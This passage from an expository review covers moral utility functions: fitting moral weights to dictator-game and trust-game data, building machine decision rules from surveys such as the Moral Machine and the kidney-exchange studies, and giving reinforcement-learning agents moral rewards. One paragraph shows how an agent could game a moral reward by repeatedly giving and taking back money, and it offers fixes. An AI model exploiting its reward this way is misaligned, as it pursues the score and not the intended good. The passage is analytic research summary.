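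The size of the effect doesn't measure moral weight either. In Capraro and Perc's formula, a person gives when μ times the moral gap is greater than the cost, so a new word only changes the choices of people who were already close to that threshold. There may be many such people when giving costs nothing, and hardly any when it costs a month's wages. Capraro and Vanzo kept the stake at 50 cents, so their data can't show how much money a point of rightness is worth. To measure that, an experimenter has to vary the money as well as the words.

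Separate moral ratings narrow the possible explanations by showing that the words which change behaviour also change judgments of right and wrong. But a word that suggests the money has an owner would change both, so an experimenter could state who owns the money in every version. She could also put the choices in sealed envelopes, as Chen and Schonger did. If people still avoided "stealing" when their answer would almost certainly be shredded, they probably wouldn't be trying to impress the researcher, though they might still want to think well of themselves.

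## Estimates from data: how well moral utility functions fit and predict human choices

Capraro and Perc's formula assumes that people trade money against doing right. If so, there is an amount of money they would give up to do right. To estimate it, economists collect choices in which both the money and the moral ratings vary, and look for the weights that best fit those choices.

### How to estimate a weight

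People in the same situation choose differently, so no single weight can fit every choice exactly. Economists therefore use a choice model in which higher utility only makes an option more likely. In the logit model, which is the usual one, each option gets a score:

score = b · (dollars the player keeps) + γ · (rating of the action)

The probability of choosing an option is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all the options. With two options, each has a 50% chance if their scores are equal, and an option that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73% chance.

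Suppose a dictator must either keep $10 or give half of it away. Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), found average ratings of −0.80 for keeping everything and 0.87 for an even split, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the table, b is fixed at 0.656 and γ takes two values.

| | γ = 0 | γ = 1.858 |
|---|---|---|
| Score for keeping $10 | 6.56 | 5.07 |
| Score for giving $5 | 3.28 | 4.90 |
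| Probability of keeping | 96.4% | 54.4% |
| Probability of giving | 3.6% | 45.6% |

If one person keeps the money and another gives half, the probability of that pair of choices is 0.964 × 0.036, or about 3.5%, when γ is zero. It is about 25% when γ is 1.858, so 1.858 fits much better. With real data, a computer searches for the values of b and γ that make the full set of observed choices most probable.

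Dividing γ by b gives the dollar value of one point on the rating scale, here 1.858/0.656, or $2.83. Neither weight has a meaning in dollars on its own, because doubling both would make people's choices more predictable but leave this value unchanged.

### The standard game and the "bully" game

Krupka and Weber estimated these weights from two dictator games. In the standard game, the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with nothing. In the "bully" game, each starts with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Both games allow the same eleven divisions of the money, but to end up with $8, the dictator must give $2 in the standard game and take $3 in the bully game.

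First, 199 people rated the actions in one of the games without playing it, and won $5 or $10 if their answer for a randomly drawn action matched the most common answer in their session. This rewarded raters for reporting what they thought others would say, even if they disagreed. The four-point scale had no neutral label, because raters trying to match each other might have chosen it by default.

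| Final division (dictator, recipient) | Rating in the standard game | Rating in the bully game |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Taking looks worse than failing to give, and the difference is largest for divisions between the two extremes. Krupka and Weber therefore predicted more even splits in the bully game. They also predicted that a larger share of the dictators who kept more than half would keep everything.

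They tested this on 106 other students, who divided real dollar bills between two envelopes in a hallway where nobody could see what they did. The next table compares the students' choices with the probabilities that follow from the published ratings and weights.

| Recipient ends up with | Standard game, actual | Standard game, formula | Bully game, actual | Bully game, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
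| Nothing | 31% | 23% | 30% | 24% |
| $1 to $4 | 46% | 48% | 28% | 40% |
| $5 | 15% | 19% | 33% | 27% |
| More than $5 | 8% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The formula predicts changes in the right direction, but they are only a little under half the actual size, even though its weights come from these same choices.

The evidence is fairly good for the first prediction but weaker for the second. Of the dictators who left the recipient less than $5, 40% left nothing in the standard game and 52% in the bully game. Krupka and Weber report a p-value of 0.03, using a method that allows for similarities among students in the same session. But the study had at most 13 sessions, and that method can overstate significance with so few. A simple comparison of the two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.3.

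Later research has cast doubt on the effect of the taking frame. Capraro and colleagues name four studies that did not find it: a 1996 study by Eckel and Grossman, which predates the bully game, and later ones by Dreber and colleagues, Halvorsen, and Hauge and colleagues. Swope and colleagues did find the effect in 2008.

These failed replications may count less against the formula than they seem to. The average recipient got $2.46 in the standard game and $3.11 in the bully game, a difference of 65 cents. The fitted formula implies averages of about $2.70 and $2.88, only 18 cents apart, because it predicts few extra even splits, and these replace gifts of $1 to $4 rather than gifts of nothing. An experiment with 50 dictators in each version would usually miss a difference that small. The failures therefore suggest that the 65-cent difference was partly luck, but they are weak evidence against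 the idea that norms affect giving. A better replication would collect new ratings and compare the whole distribution of gifts.

### Whether the price stays the same

A weight is more useful if it also applies to experiments other than those used to estimate it. Krupka and Weber collected ratings for two older experiments and fitted the formula to each. They report how much money a person would give up to take a "very appropriate" action instead of a "very inappropriate" one, a difference of two points.

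- In their own experiment the price was $5.66.
- In the experiment by Lazear and colleagues, where dictators could leave the game, it was $5.68. Raters gave leaving with $10 a −0.07, compared with about −0.8 for staying and keeping $10.
- In List's experiment, where some dictators could take $1, it was $2.67. Giving nothing got −0.75 in the ordinary game and −0.26 when taking was possible.

Krupka and Weber describe the weights as fairly constant because the differences between experiments were not statistically significant when they tested each weight separately. But the estimate from List's experiment is less than half the others. His dictators had $5 to give away and the others had $10, so the price is a little over half of the available money in all three. Three experiments are too few to establish a rule, but perhaps people give up a share of what is at stake rather than a fixed number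 of dollars.

An experiment with smaller stakes gave a similar result. At $2.83 a point, a rating gap of 0.18 should outweigh 50 cents. The gap between "steal" and "don't steal" was presumably far larger, yet about 70% of the people in Capraro and Vanzo's experiment chose "steal" for 50 cents. The comparison is rough because they were a different population rating a different kind of norm.

Krupka and Weber also used the weights from their own experiment to predict behaviour in the other two without refitting. The predictions got the main effects right but overestimated fair behaviour in the $5 games. The same weights predicted key features of a further experiment, in which many dictators chose not to find out how their decision would affect the recipient. These predictions are better evidence than a good fit, but they concern the effects of changes within one family of games, and Krupka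 and Weber warn that games involving reciprocity and uncertainty may be harder to predict.

### Personal norms or social norms

All of these ratings measure injunctive norms. Capraro and Perc claimed in 2021 that a formula based on personal norms has more predictive power because it explains behaviour in more games. They describe how to estimate the moral weight μ on personal norms but don't estimate it.

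They argue largely by comparing separate experiments that reminded people of different norms. Schram and Charness found that advice about what others thought was right didn't increase private gifts. Dimant, van Kleef and Shalvi promoted injunctive and descriptive norms in a game where lying paid, and neither made people more honest. D'Adda and colleagues found that information about what others do had only a marginal effect on private gifts, and the effect vanished in a second game. By contrast, asking people what they personally thought was right made them more generous or cooperative in several experiments.

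This doesn't show which norm predicts behaviour better. The experiments used different games and reminders, and some reminders may be more noticeable than others. A reminder can also fail because people already have the norm in mind. For example, people know that others disapprove of lying, so reminding them may change nothing, even if that disapproval is why many of them tell the truth.

Closer comparisons of norms have had mixed results. The personal and social questions in the 2019 study of moral nudges worked about equally well. Capraro and Perc themselves cite a working paper on the trade-off game in which the two kinds of reminder had similar effects. In that paper, when the personal and injunctive norms conflicted, some people followed the personal norm and others the injunctive one. In another trade-off experiment, people tended to follow their personal norm over the descriptive one.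 In a dictator game where the descriptive and injunctive norms conflicted, people tended to follow the descriptive norm.

Capraro and Perc also cite Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's traffic-light task as evidence for personal norms. People who waited longer at red lights gave more as dictators, returned more as trustees and rejected more low offers as responders. This is good evidence that a general respect for rules affects all three behaviours. But stopping at a red light is a public rule, and a person may obey it because she thinks others expect her to, so the result fits either personal or social norms.

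A fair test would collect personal and social ratings of the same actions, fit a model with each, and see which better predicts choices not used in the fitting. Bašić and Verrina came closer to this when they fitted their formula with both norms, and each norm helped to predict choices alongside the other. That supports adding personal norms to Krupka and Weber's formula but not dropping social norms, and the 2021 claim seems too strong.

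### Problems with the ratings

Personal norms are also harder to measure. Suppose morality has no influence on a group of dictators. Half keep the money because they want it, then say that keeping it was fine. The other half give because they dislike inequality, then say that keeping it would have been wrong. The ratings would predict the choices perfectly, and a regression would find a large μ, even though the ratings only justify choices made for other reasons.

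Paying raters to match other people's ratings protects better against self-serving answers. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, collected ratings of dictator-game gifts from dictators, recipients and uninvolved people, and found no difference between the roles. If raters were making excuses, dictators should have rated selfish choices more favourably than the others did. This protection doesn't extend to personal norms, which an experimenter cannot check.

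Krupka and Weber point out that their data don't fit the possibility that raters coordinate on what they expect most people to do, rather than on a norm. In the standard game, 83% of raters called the even split "very appropriate", but only 15% of dictators chose it. Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *When in Rome*, applied the method to tipping and punctuality, where customs differ between countries. In an earlier version of that work, foreign-born students changed their ratings depending on whether they had to match American students or people from their home country, which suggests that the method picks up real knowledge of local norms.

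An average rating can hide disagreement among raters. Giving away all $10 had a mildly positive average of 0.18, but 43% of raters called it "very appropriate" and 26% called it "very inappropriate". The scoring also assumes that the four labels are evenly spaced, so moving from "very inappropriate" to "somewhat inappropriate" counts as much as moving from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate".

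How an experimenter asks for the choices also matters. In 2020, Roland Bénabou, Armin Falk, Luca Henkel and Jean Tirole had people choose between money and a life-saving donation, using either a single price or a list of prices. Which method made people look more moral depended on how visible their decisions were. Estimates of a moral weight may therefore differ between methods.

### Separating Kantian concern from dislike of inequality

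*Homo moralis*, who asks what would happen if everyone acted as she does, needs no ratings, because the theory calculates the right action from the payoffs. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, estimated how much weight people give to this test alongside their feelings about inequality. The article appeared in a journal in 2024. Its main formula has four parts:

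utility = (1 − κ) · own money − α · amount behind − β · amount ahead + κ · own money if the partner used the same strategy

All four are expected amounts. α and β measure dislike of being behind and of being ahead, as in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. κ is the Kantian weight.

At Tilburg University, 136 people played 18 games: six prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moved first, six trust games and six ultimatum games. Participants had an equal chance of moving first or second, and had to say what they would do in each position. They also reported what they expected others to do, and could earn money for accurate predictions. Researchers have since given these three kinds of game to the language model GPT-4o, as in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026).

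These expectations are needed to separate the motives. In one pair of trust games, each player gets 30 points if the first player doesn't invest. If she invests and her partner gives some back, each gets 50 points in one game and 70 in the other. If he keeps everything, she gets 10 and he gets 90.

If the investor is sure that her partner would keep everything, R doesn't affect what either of them will receive if she invests, so a player who cares about actual payments, including how unequal they are, should make the same decision in both games. But suppose she is a Kantian who would give money back in her partner's place. If everyone followed her plan, investing would bring her R points instead of 30.

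Her actual loss from investing is 20 points, and she has a 50% chance of moving first, so she expects to lose 10. If we ignore any dislike of being behind, she invests when κ(R − 30) is greater than 10(1 − κ). This means κ must be above one third when R is 50, but only above 0.2 when R is 70. Someone with a κ of 0.25 would therefore invest when R is 70 but not when R is 50.

The share of people who invested rose from 18% to 46%. But they also expected more partners to give money back (31% instead of 19%), which would give a selfish player more reason to invest too. Van Leeuwen and Alger needed the reported expectations to tell these explanations apart.

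Van Leeuwen and Alger then fitted the formula with a logit model. For 24 people, at least one estimate was above 2 or below −2, which suggests that the formula doesn't describe their choices or that they chose almost at random. The main results cover the other 112 people. A single fit to all of those people's choices, as if one person had made them, gave α = 0.16, β = 0.24 and κ = 0.10.

So people seem to have a small Kantian concern. In the prisoner's dilemma that illustrated *homo moralis* above, a player needed a κ of at least 0.22 to cooperate, whatever she expected her partner to do. A κ of 0.10 would not be enough without another motive.

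The estimates also depend on how people feel about risk. They assume that each extra point is worth the same, although most participants avoided risk in a separate lottery task. When van Leeuwen and Alger assumed instead that extra points matter less to people who have more, the formula fitted better, κ doubled to 0.20, and β, which measures dislike of being ahead, fell from 0.24 to −0.01. This apparent dislike may partly be caution, since proposing an even split in the ultimatum game avoids the risk of a rejection.

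### Differences between people

Modelling a population as one representative person can be misleading. If half of the population would give up nothing to do right and the other half would give up $10, the average is $5. But an offer of $6 to do wrong would persuade all of the first half, who would have done it for a cent, and none of the second.

Van Leeuwen and Alger therefore let the computer sort people into types, each with its own weights. Two types fit far better than one.

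| | First type | Second type |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 62% | 38% |
| α (dislike of being behind) | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| β (dislike of being ahead) | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| κ (Kantian concern) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Always defects in the prisoner's dilemma | 40% of cases | 84% of cases |
| Neither invests nor gives back in the trust game | not the most common plan | 83% of cases |

The types have the same Kantian concern but behave very differently, almost entirely because of differences in β. Van Leeuwen and Alger stress that every type has a positive κ. This regularity is interesting, but it also means that κ is of little use for predicting who will cooperate.

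The second type is harder to label. In a 2021 draft, van Leeuwen and Alger described it as combining Kantian morality with spite, meaning that its members enjoy being ahead. In the later version, β is zero for this type, which indicates no spite, but spite reappears when the formula allows for risk aversion.

Estimates for individuals vary even more, with β ranging from −1.55 to 1.08. Each person made only 18 sets of decisions, so many of these estimates must be imprecise. Van Leeuwen and Alger also tested which version of the formula best described each person, penalising every extra weight. They included reciprocity as a further possible motive, meaning that people care more or less about inequality depending on how their partner has just behaved. The best version included β for 69% of people and κ for only 19%. For another 19%, the best version included only their own money.

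### Predicting a game left out of the fit

Adding weights to a utility function nearly always improves its fit to choices already made. To test prediction, van Leeuwen and Alger left out one game at a time, estimated each person's weights from the other 17, and predicted that person's full plan for the omitted game. Random guessing would be correct 20.8% of the time.

| Motives in the formula | Plans predicted correctly |
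|---|---|
| Own money | 48.8% |
| Own money and inequality | 55.2% |
| Own money, inequality and Kantian concern | 55.5% |
| Own money, inequality and reciprocity | 59.1% |
| All of these | 58.8% |

Including feelings about inequality raises predictive accuracy by more than six percentage points. Kantian concern raises it by only 0.3 points, and makes predictions very slightly worse once the formula includes reciprocity, even though it clearly improved the fit. However, when the formula allows for caution about risk and uses only one or two types, the versions with Kantian concern (κ) predict substantially better than those without it.

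Even this was an easy test, because the missing game always resembled five others that the same person had played. The dictator game is a harder test. With random roles, the Kantian part of the formula is the same for every gift, so a person gives half if 2β is greater than 1 − κ and otherwise gives nothing. When van Leeuwen and Alger sorted people into three types, only one type, 17% of the sample, met this condition (β = 0.47, κ = 0.15). The weights imply that the other 83% would maximise their utility by giving nothing, but in the two experiments that Fehr and Schmidt discussed, only 20% and about 40% gave nothing. The random part of the choice model would produce more gifts, but most of people's generosity would then count as error.

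## Surveys and interviews: learning moral utilities from people for use in machines

The weights in the last section came from choices that cost people money. Between about 2016 and 2020, computer scientists used a similar method to give machines a moral utility function, but they asked people about imaginary strangers. They wanted a rule that a program could apply to cases nobody had judged.

### From pairs of choices to a rule

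Researchers describe each option by a few features, ask people to choose between many pairs of options, and use each person's choices to fit a weight for each feature. They then combine everyone's weights into one rule.

Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and we know only how many years of life the transplant would add for each and how many children each has. If they have the same number of children but one would gain 10 more years, a respondent chooses that patient 73% of the time. If they would gain the same number of years but one has an extra child, she chooses that patient 62% of the time. In the logit model, these rates correspond to score differences of 1 and 0.5. A year is therefore worth 0.1 and a child 0.5, so to her one child counts as much as five years.

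The weights also apply to pairs she has never seen. For example, patient A, who would gain 20 years and has no children, scores 2. Patient B, who would gain 10 years and has three children, scores 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and gets the kidney.

Suppose a second respondent gives a year the same weight but a child only 0.1. The simplest way to combine the two respondents' preferences is to average their weights, which gives a child a weight of 0.3. B's score falls to 1.9, and the kidney goes to A.

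As a side effect, averaging gives more influence to people whose answers are more predictable, because the model gives them larger weights. A person who always follows her own trade-off has more influence than someone who has the same trade-off but often wavers.

### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of this kind was the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars. In each of a session's 13 dilemmas, a car's brakes have failed and the visitor decides which of two groups it should kill. The groups are drawn from 20 types of character, including pregnant women, executives, doctors and dogs. The characters may be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians may be crossing against a red light. By October 2017 the site had collected over 30 million answers from more than 3 million people (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018, *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision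 Making*).

The model replaces the characters with 18 more abstract features. Saving a female doctor, for example, adds the weights for "female" and "doctor", and the utility of an outcome is the sum of these weights over everyone saved. Thirteen answers are too few to estimate 18 weights, so the model assumes that each person's weights vary around the average of a group, such as a country. Its estimate for each person starts at the group's average and moves away as far as that person's answers justify.

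The researchers tested the model by using each person's first eight answers to predict the other five. Predictions improved as the model included more people, up to the 128 they tried. They didn't improve in a version that treated each person separately, because it didn't use anyone else's answers. In a separate American sample, people also took longer over dilemmas where the model gave each choice a chance of about 50%. The fitted utilities therefore seem to capture how hard a choice is, though this doesn't show that people add up weights in their heads.

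In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) turned the same survey into a system that could choose for a car. They used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, fitted 23 weights to each person's answers and averaged the weights across people. In a new dilemma, the system picks the option with the highest average utility.

The method is called voting because of a theorem. Given the noise the model assumes, the option with the highest utility also wins or ties under most familiar voting rules, so a designer doesn't have to choose between the rules. But the theorem is about an imaginary electorate generated from the averaged weights, and most real voters can prefer a different option from the one with the highest average utility. If two people favour option A by 1 point each and a third favours B by 4, B has the higher average utility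 even though the majority prefers A.

In practice this seldom mattered. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the system's choices with the results of a simulated vote among the individual models in 3,000 test dilemmas. The two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. This is good evidence that the average can stand in for the individual models, but not that those models describe the people, much less that the choices are right.

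The individual models are the weak point, because each person gave only about 14 answers, fewer than the number of weights. In a test on simulated voters with 20 features, models fitted to 30 answers per voter picked the same winner as the true weights only 74.6% of the time. With 100 answers, this rose to 88.2%. Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the error to cancel out across a million people. This is plausible for random errors, but a prejudice that most respondents share would remain after averaging.

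They presented the system as a proof of concept, for use only when every technical way of avoiding the accident had failed and the law did not specify what to do. They also questioned whether gender and profession should affect who lives, and pointed out that the survey does not cover probabilities or degrees of injury.

Two later papers on the same data, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) and *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), add moral rules to the sum of utilities for the characters saved. In the second paper, these rules include a penalty for crossing illegally. Both papers also train a more flexible machine-learning model to help improve the simple one.

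Some of Noothigattu's team applied the voting method to 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh organisation that decides where to send donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom answered up to 100 questions. The models built from their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. The method seems much better suited to this task than to the self-driving car, because the voters knew the subject and had to live with the results.

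### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

A patient who needs a kidney may have a friend who is willing to donate but isn't a compatible donor. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a transplant. Several sets often tie for the most transplants, so the algorithm needs a way to choose among them.

For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues first asked 100 people which facts about a patient should count. Age came first with 80 mentions, but the instructions had given it as an example. Health problems linked to behaviour came next (53), followed by other health problems (44). Only 18 people mentioned dependents.

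The researchers combined the top three attributes to create eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people then compared all 28 pairs. The researchers gave each patient a score, so that a patient's chance of being chosen over another is their own score divided by the sum of the two scores. This is the logit model in another form. The last column of the table shows a second set of scores that the researchers used as a check.

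| Patient | Score from the survey | Nearly equal score, same order |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drank, cancer | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30, drank heavily, healthy | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70, rarely drank, healthy | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30, drank heavily, cancer | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70, rarely drank, cancer | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70, drank heavily, healthy | 0.011 | 0.994 |
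| 70, drank heavily, cancer | 0.003 | 0.993 |

People choose the first patient over the second in 1/1.236, or 81%, of comparisons. The scores reflect how often people choose a patient, so they don't show that the first patient's life is worth four times as much. The first patient's score would be high even if nearly everyone chose that patient but thought the difference very small. The survey also didn't ask anyone to weigh one patient against two. Freedman and colleagues therefore had their algorithm first find the largest possible number of transplants, and used the scores only to choose between solutions of that size.

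In 20 five-year simulations, run with and without the scores, about 61.7% of pairs found a match either way. Without the scores, every type of patient had roughly that chance of a match, but with them the highest-scoring type found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type. Almost all of the change affected pairs whose blood types make them hard to match, such as those with a type O patient, since most other pairs find a match whatever their score.

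Replacing the survey scores with the nearly equal ones changed very little, though the two sets can disagree. For example, saving the first and last patients in the table has a higher total than saving the second and third under the survey scores (1.003 against 0.339), but a slightly lower total under the nearly equal scores (1.993 against 1.997). Such conflicts were evidently rare in the simulations, so the survey mostly contributed a ranking.

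Freedman and colleagues advised against using their weights in a real exchange without involving doctors, patients and other affected people. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) continued the work with data from the same group at Duke University and focused on how respondents differed.

### The same question on different days

Most of these surveys ask each person a question once. If people would answer differently tomorrow, the fitted weights may partly record a mood.

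Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which were repeated in every session with the patients and features in a different order. The researchers recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, and analysed responses from the 19 and 52 who answered at least half the questions.

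On easy cases, people made their own usual choice about 99% of the time. On the four cases that really divided the respondents, they departed from it about 10% to 14% of the time. Someone who answered by coin toss in all 20 of the second study's repetitions would depart from their more common answer about 41% of the time. But this measure makes people look steadier than they are. Given the spread between people that the study found, two answers by the same person to one of its hard cases would differ about one time in five.

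Carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause, because in the second study people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. They also wavered more when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. A logit model predicts this, so the wavering is consistent with describing people with a noisy utility function. But it creates a practical problem, because the close cases that reveal the most about a person's trade-offs are also the ones where her answers are least reliable. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) gives a related warning that the performance of programs that choose each question based on earlier answers depends on how much people's responses vary and on what the program assumes about their preferences.

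Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person on different days agreed 79.6% of the time, only 6.2 percentage points more than models of different people (73.4%). Some of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers, since even models of a simulated respondent who followed one fixed rule agreed just 88.6% of the time.

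The samples were small, and many people dropped out. A hospital could reduce the problem by repeating its hardest questions or by averaging over many respondents, but averaging wouldn't help someone who wants a program to reflect her own values.

### Whether people add up points

Even people who answer with perfect consistency might not be using a weighted sum. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation and asked them to explain their choices.

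Some of them reasoned like the model. One gave a patient "3 points" for three advantages and gave more weight to the more important ones. Many said that assigning weights was the strategy closest to their own, though they could only say which features mattered more, not by how much. But 10 of the 20 used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature in a way that a plain weighted sum cannot represent. Four changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature mattered, and six were unsure of their judgments.

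One participant cared whether a patient had any children, but saw no real difference between one child and two. The weights in the two-feature example would misrepresent this preference, because they add 0.5 for every child. A simple fix is to replace the number of children with a feature that is 1 for parents and 0 for everyone else. Another participant put more weight on waiting time when the patients were similar in other ways, and a modeller could try to capture that by adding terms for combinations of features.

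Several people ignored small differences, which causes a more serious problem. One looked first at years of life and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years.

| Patient | Years gained | Children |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 13 | 1 |
| C | 16 | 0 |

A and B are close in age, so A beats B on children, and B beats C for the same reason. But A and C are six years apart, so C beats A. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them, however many features the modeller adds. Ignoring small differences is a sensible way for the person to save effort, but a fitted utility function will sometimes choose differently from the procedure she says she follows.

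It's hard to say how much this matters for prediction, because people's accounts of their own reasoning can be wrong and 20 interviews can't show how common each habit is. A weighted sum is a tolerable approximation to Freedman's data for the whole population. If it were exact, cancer would divide a patient's score by the same number whatever the patient's age and drinking, but the number varies between 2.9 and 4.2. Keswani and colleagues argue, however, that people will trust a moral machine more if it handles the relevant facts as they do, and a good average fit doesn't provide that. Most of their participants wanted significant human oversight of any such system.

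### From what people prefer to what is right

Even a perfect survey would face the objection, mentioned earlier, that fitted utilities show what people prefer and not what is right. Tae Wan Kim and colleagues (not the Kim who modelled the Moral Machine data) base this objection on the old philosophical point that nobody can validly infer what ought to be done from a description of what is. For example, it doesn't follow from "few people are honest" that dishonesty is ethical.

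A designer could fill the gap with an extra premise, such as "machines ought to reflect the values we observe in people". Tae Wan Kim and colleagues reject this premise because whole societies have condoned slavery and racism. A designer who removes the unethical answers is relying on her own principles, and should state and defend them. Calling the fitted numbers "utilities" doesn't fill the gap either, since they aren't utilities in Bentham's sense and may reflect a dislike of old people.

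*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) prefers to begin with principles that are justified independently of observation. It gives the example of a man who steals a watch from a shop because he wants it and can get away with it. He can't rationally believe that he would still get away with it if everyone with those reasons stole, because the shop would improve its security, so his plan fails the test of whether everyone could act on it. Observation still has a role, since how shops respond to theft is a question of fact. Hooker, in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), suggests writing such principles in formal logic and using machine learning to help check whether the facts satisfy them.

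The objection is logically correct, but it doesn't rule out surveys. Noothigattu and colleagues note that ethicists have disagreed for centuries, and borrow the idea that without known principles we must use an "approximation as agreed upon by society". One can develop this into an argument from democratic legitimacy. A kidney exchange has to break ties somehow, and reasonable people disagree about how. A fair vote among those who must live with the rule gives the losers a reason to accept it, even if they think it mistaken. This argument contains an "ought": that people should settle shared rules by fair procedures. It doesn't claim that the majority's view is true, and it is compatible with rights that no vote can remove.

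A vote also seems a reasonable way to decide among rules that pass the ethical tests. For example, a hospital could consistently give priority to younger patients or to those who have waited longest, and it is hard to see how we could choose between these policies using the test that rules out stealing the watch.

But the legitimacy argument gives little support to the Moral Machine. Its visitors were self-selected, and they judged dilemmas on a website originally built to study how people decide. They didn't debate the options or elect anyone to be accountable for the outcome. The food charity's procedure came much closer to being legitimate.

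### Judging strangers and paying a cost

Researchers can learn less about selflessness from these surveys than the life-and-death subject suggests. A person who gives an imaginary kidney to patient A instead of patient B may be fair or prejudiced, but she gives up nothing herself.

The survey answers provide information about a person's view of what is right, but almost none about her moral weight μ. Capraro and Perc's formula has separate terms for money and rightness. In the survey, a person's money is the same whichever patient she picks, so the money term cancels out. She therefore picks the patient she thinks it right to save, whether she would pay $1 or $1,000 to do right. In a noisy model, a larger μ would make her answers more consistent, but a clearer question would have the same effect.

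People can also judge differently once they have a stake. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported in 2016 that people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more pedestrians, but preferred not to ride in one. Boerstler and colleagues likewise warn that their questions might get different answers from doctors or kidney patients.

If the aim is an impartial rule, it helps to ask people who have nothing to gain from their answers. A few of Keswani's participants worried that being parents made them favour patients with children. A ranking from disinterested people may be most of what a designer needs for a machine that divides kidneys among strangers. But if the machine spends its owner's money or time on other people, the designer also needs to know how much the owner is willing to give up, and she has to observe choices in which the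 owner gives something up to learn this.

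## Training experiments: agents that learn from a moral utility function

After choosing a utility function, a designer still has to make a machine act on it. If there are only a few options and their results are certain, a program can calculate the utility of each and choose the highest. A robot or chatbot faces too many situations for that, so designers usually train it.

### From utility to reward

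Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its reward, so the obvious way to give the agent a moral motive is to use utility as the reward. Under Capraro and Perc's formula, the reward for each act would be the money the agent gains plus μ times how right the act is.

Researchers who want reinforcement learning agents to behave ethically mostly change the reward function. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) lists 22 papers that did this and eight that changed the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The examples include a vegan version of Pac-Man, in which eating ghosts counts as unethical, and a game in which agents should put rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at each other. Few teams used the same test, and most compared their agent with one that had no ethics, so the results give little evidence about which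 moral reward works best.

A utility function designed for a single choice can reward the wrong behaviour over a long series of choices. Suppose μ is 5, giving $5 away has a rating of 0.8, and taking it back has a rating of −0.6. Giving the money has a utility of −5 + 4 = −1, and taking it back has a utility of 5 − 3 = 2. An agent that repeatedly gives and takes back the same $5 therefore gains 1 per cycle without making the recipient any richer. The designer can prevent this by rating only the final division of the money, or by checking that no loop of acts has a positive total.

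Timing also matters, because agents usually give later rewards less weight. If a reward loses 10% of its value with each step of delay, a harm 20 steps away has about 12% of its full weight. The designer may not have intended later harms to matter less.

### When different types meet

Some of the first experiments used social preferences. Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave simulated agents the two dislikes in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. For a group, the reward is roughly

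reward = own points − α · (average amount behind) − β · (average amount ahead)

In one of the games, agents could clean up waste to benefit the group. If two of five agents clean and earn nothing while the other three collect 4 points each, each collector is 4 points ahead of two of the other four agents, or 2 points ahead on average. A β of 0.5 then cuts its reward from 4 to 3. In groups where all five agents disliked being ahead, two of them consistently cleaned, and the group did well.

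Agents that disliked being ahead helped the group cooperate only if there were enough of them, whereas a few agents that disliked being behind could get a whole group to cooperate by punishing defectors. A group can therefore cooperate because some of its members are envious, so its success doesn't show that any of them are selfless. The moral part of the reward also had to arrive promptly. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty for being ahead, its benefit disappeared.

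In 2023 Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi moved from social preferences to moral theories and gave simulated players utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based rewards. The table compares simple versions of such rewards in a prisoner's dilemma that pays 5 to a lone defector, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and nothing to a lone cooperator. The utilitarian reward is the players' combined points. The equality reward, which stands for a virtue of fairness, is 1 minus the ratio of the difference between the players' points to their combined points.

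| Outcome | Agent's own points | Utilitarian reward | Equality reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the agent defects | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 | 1 |

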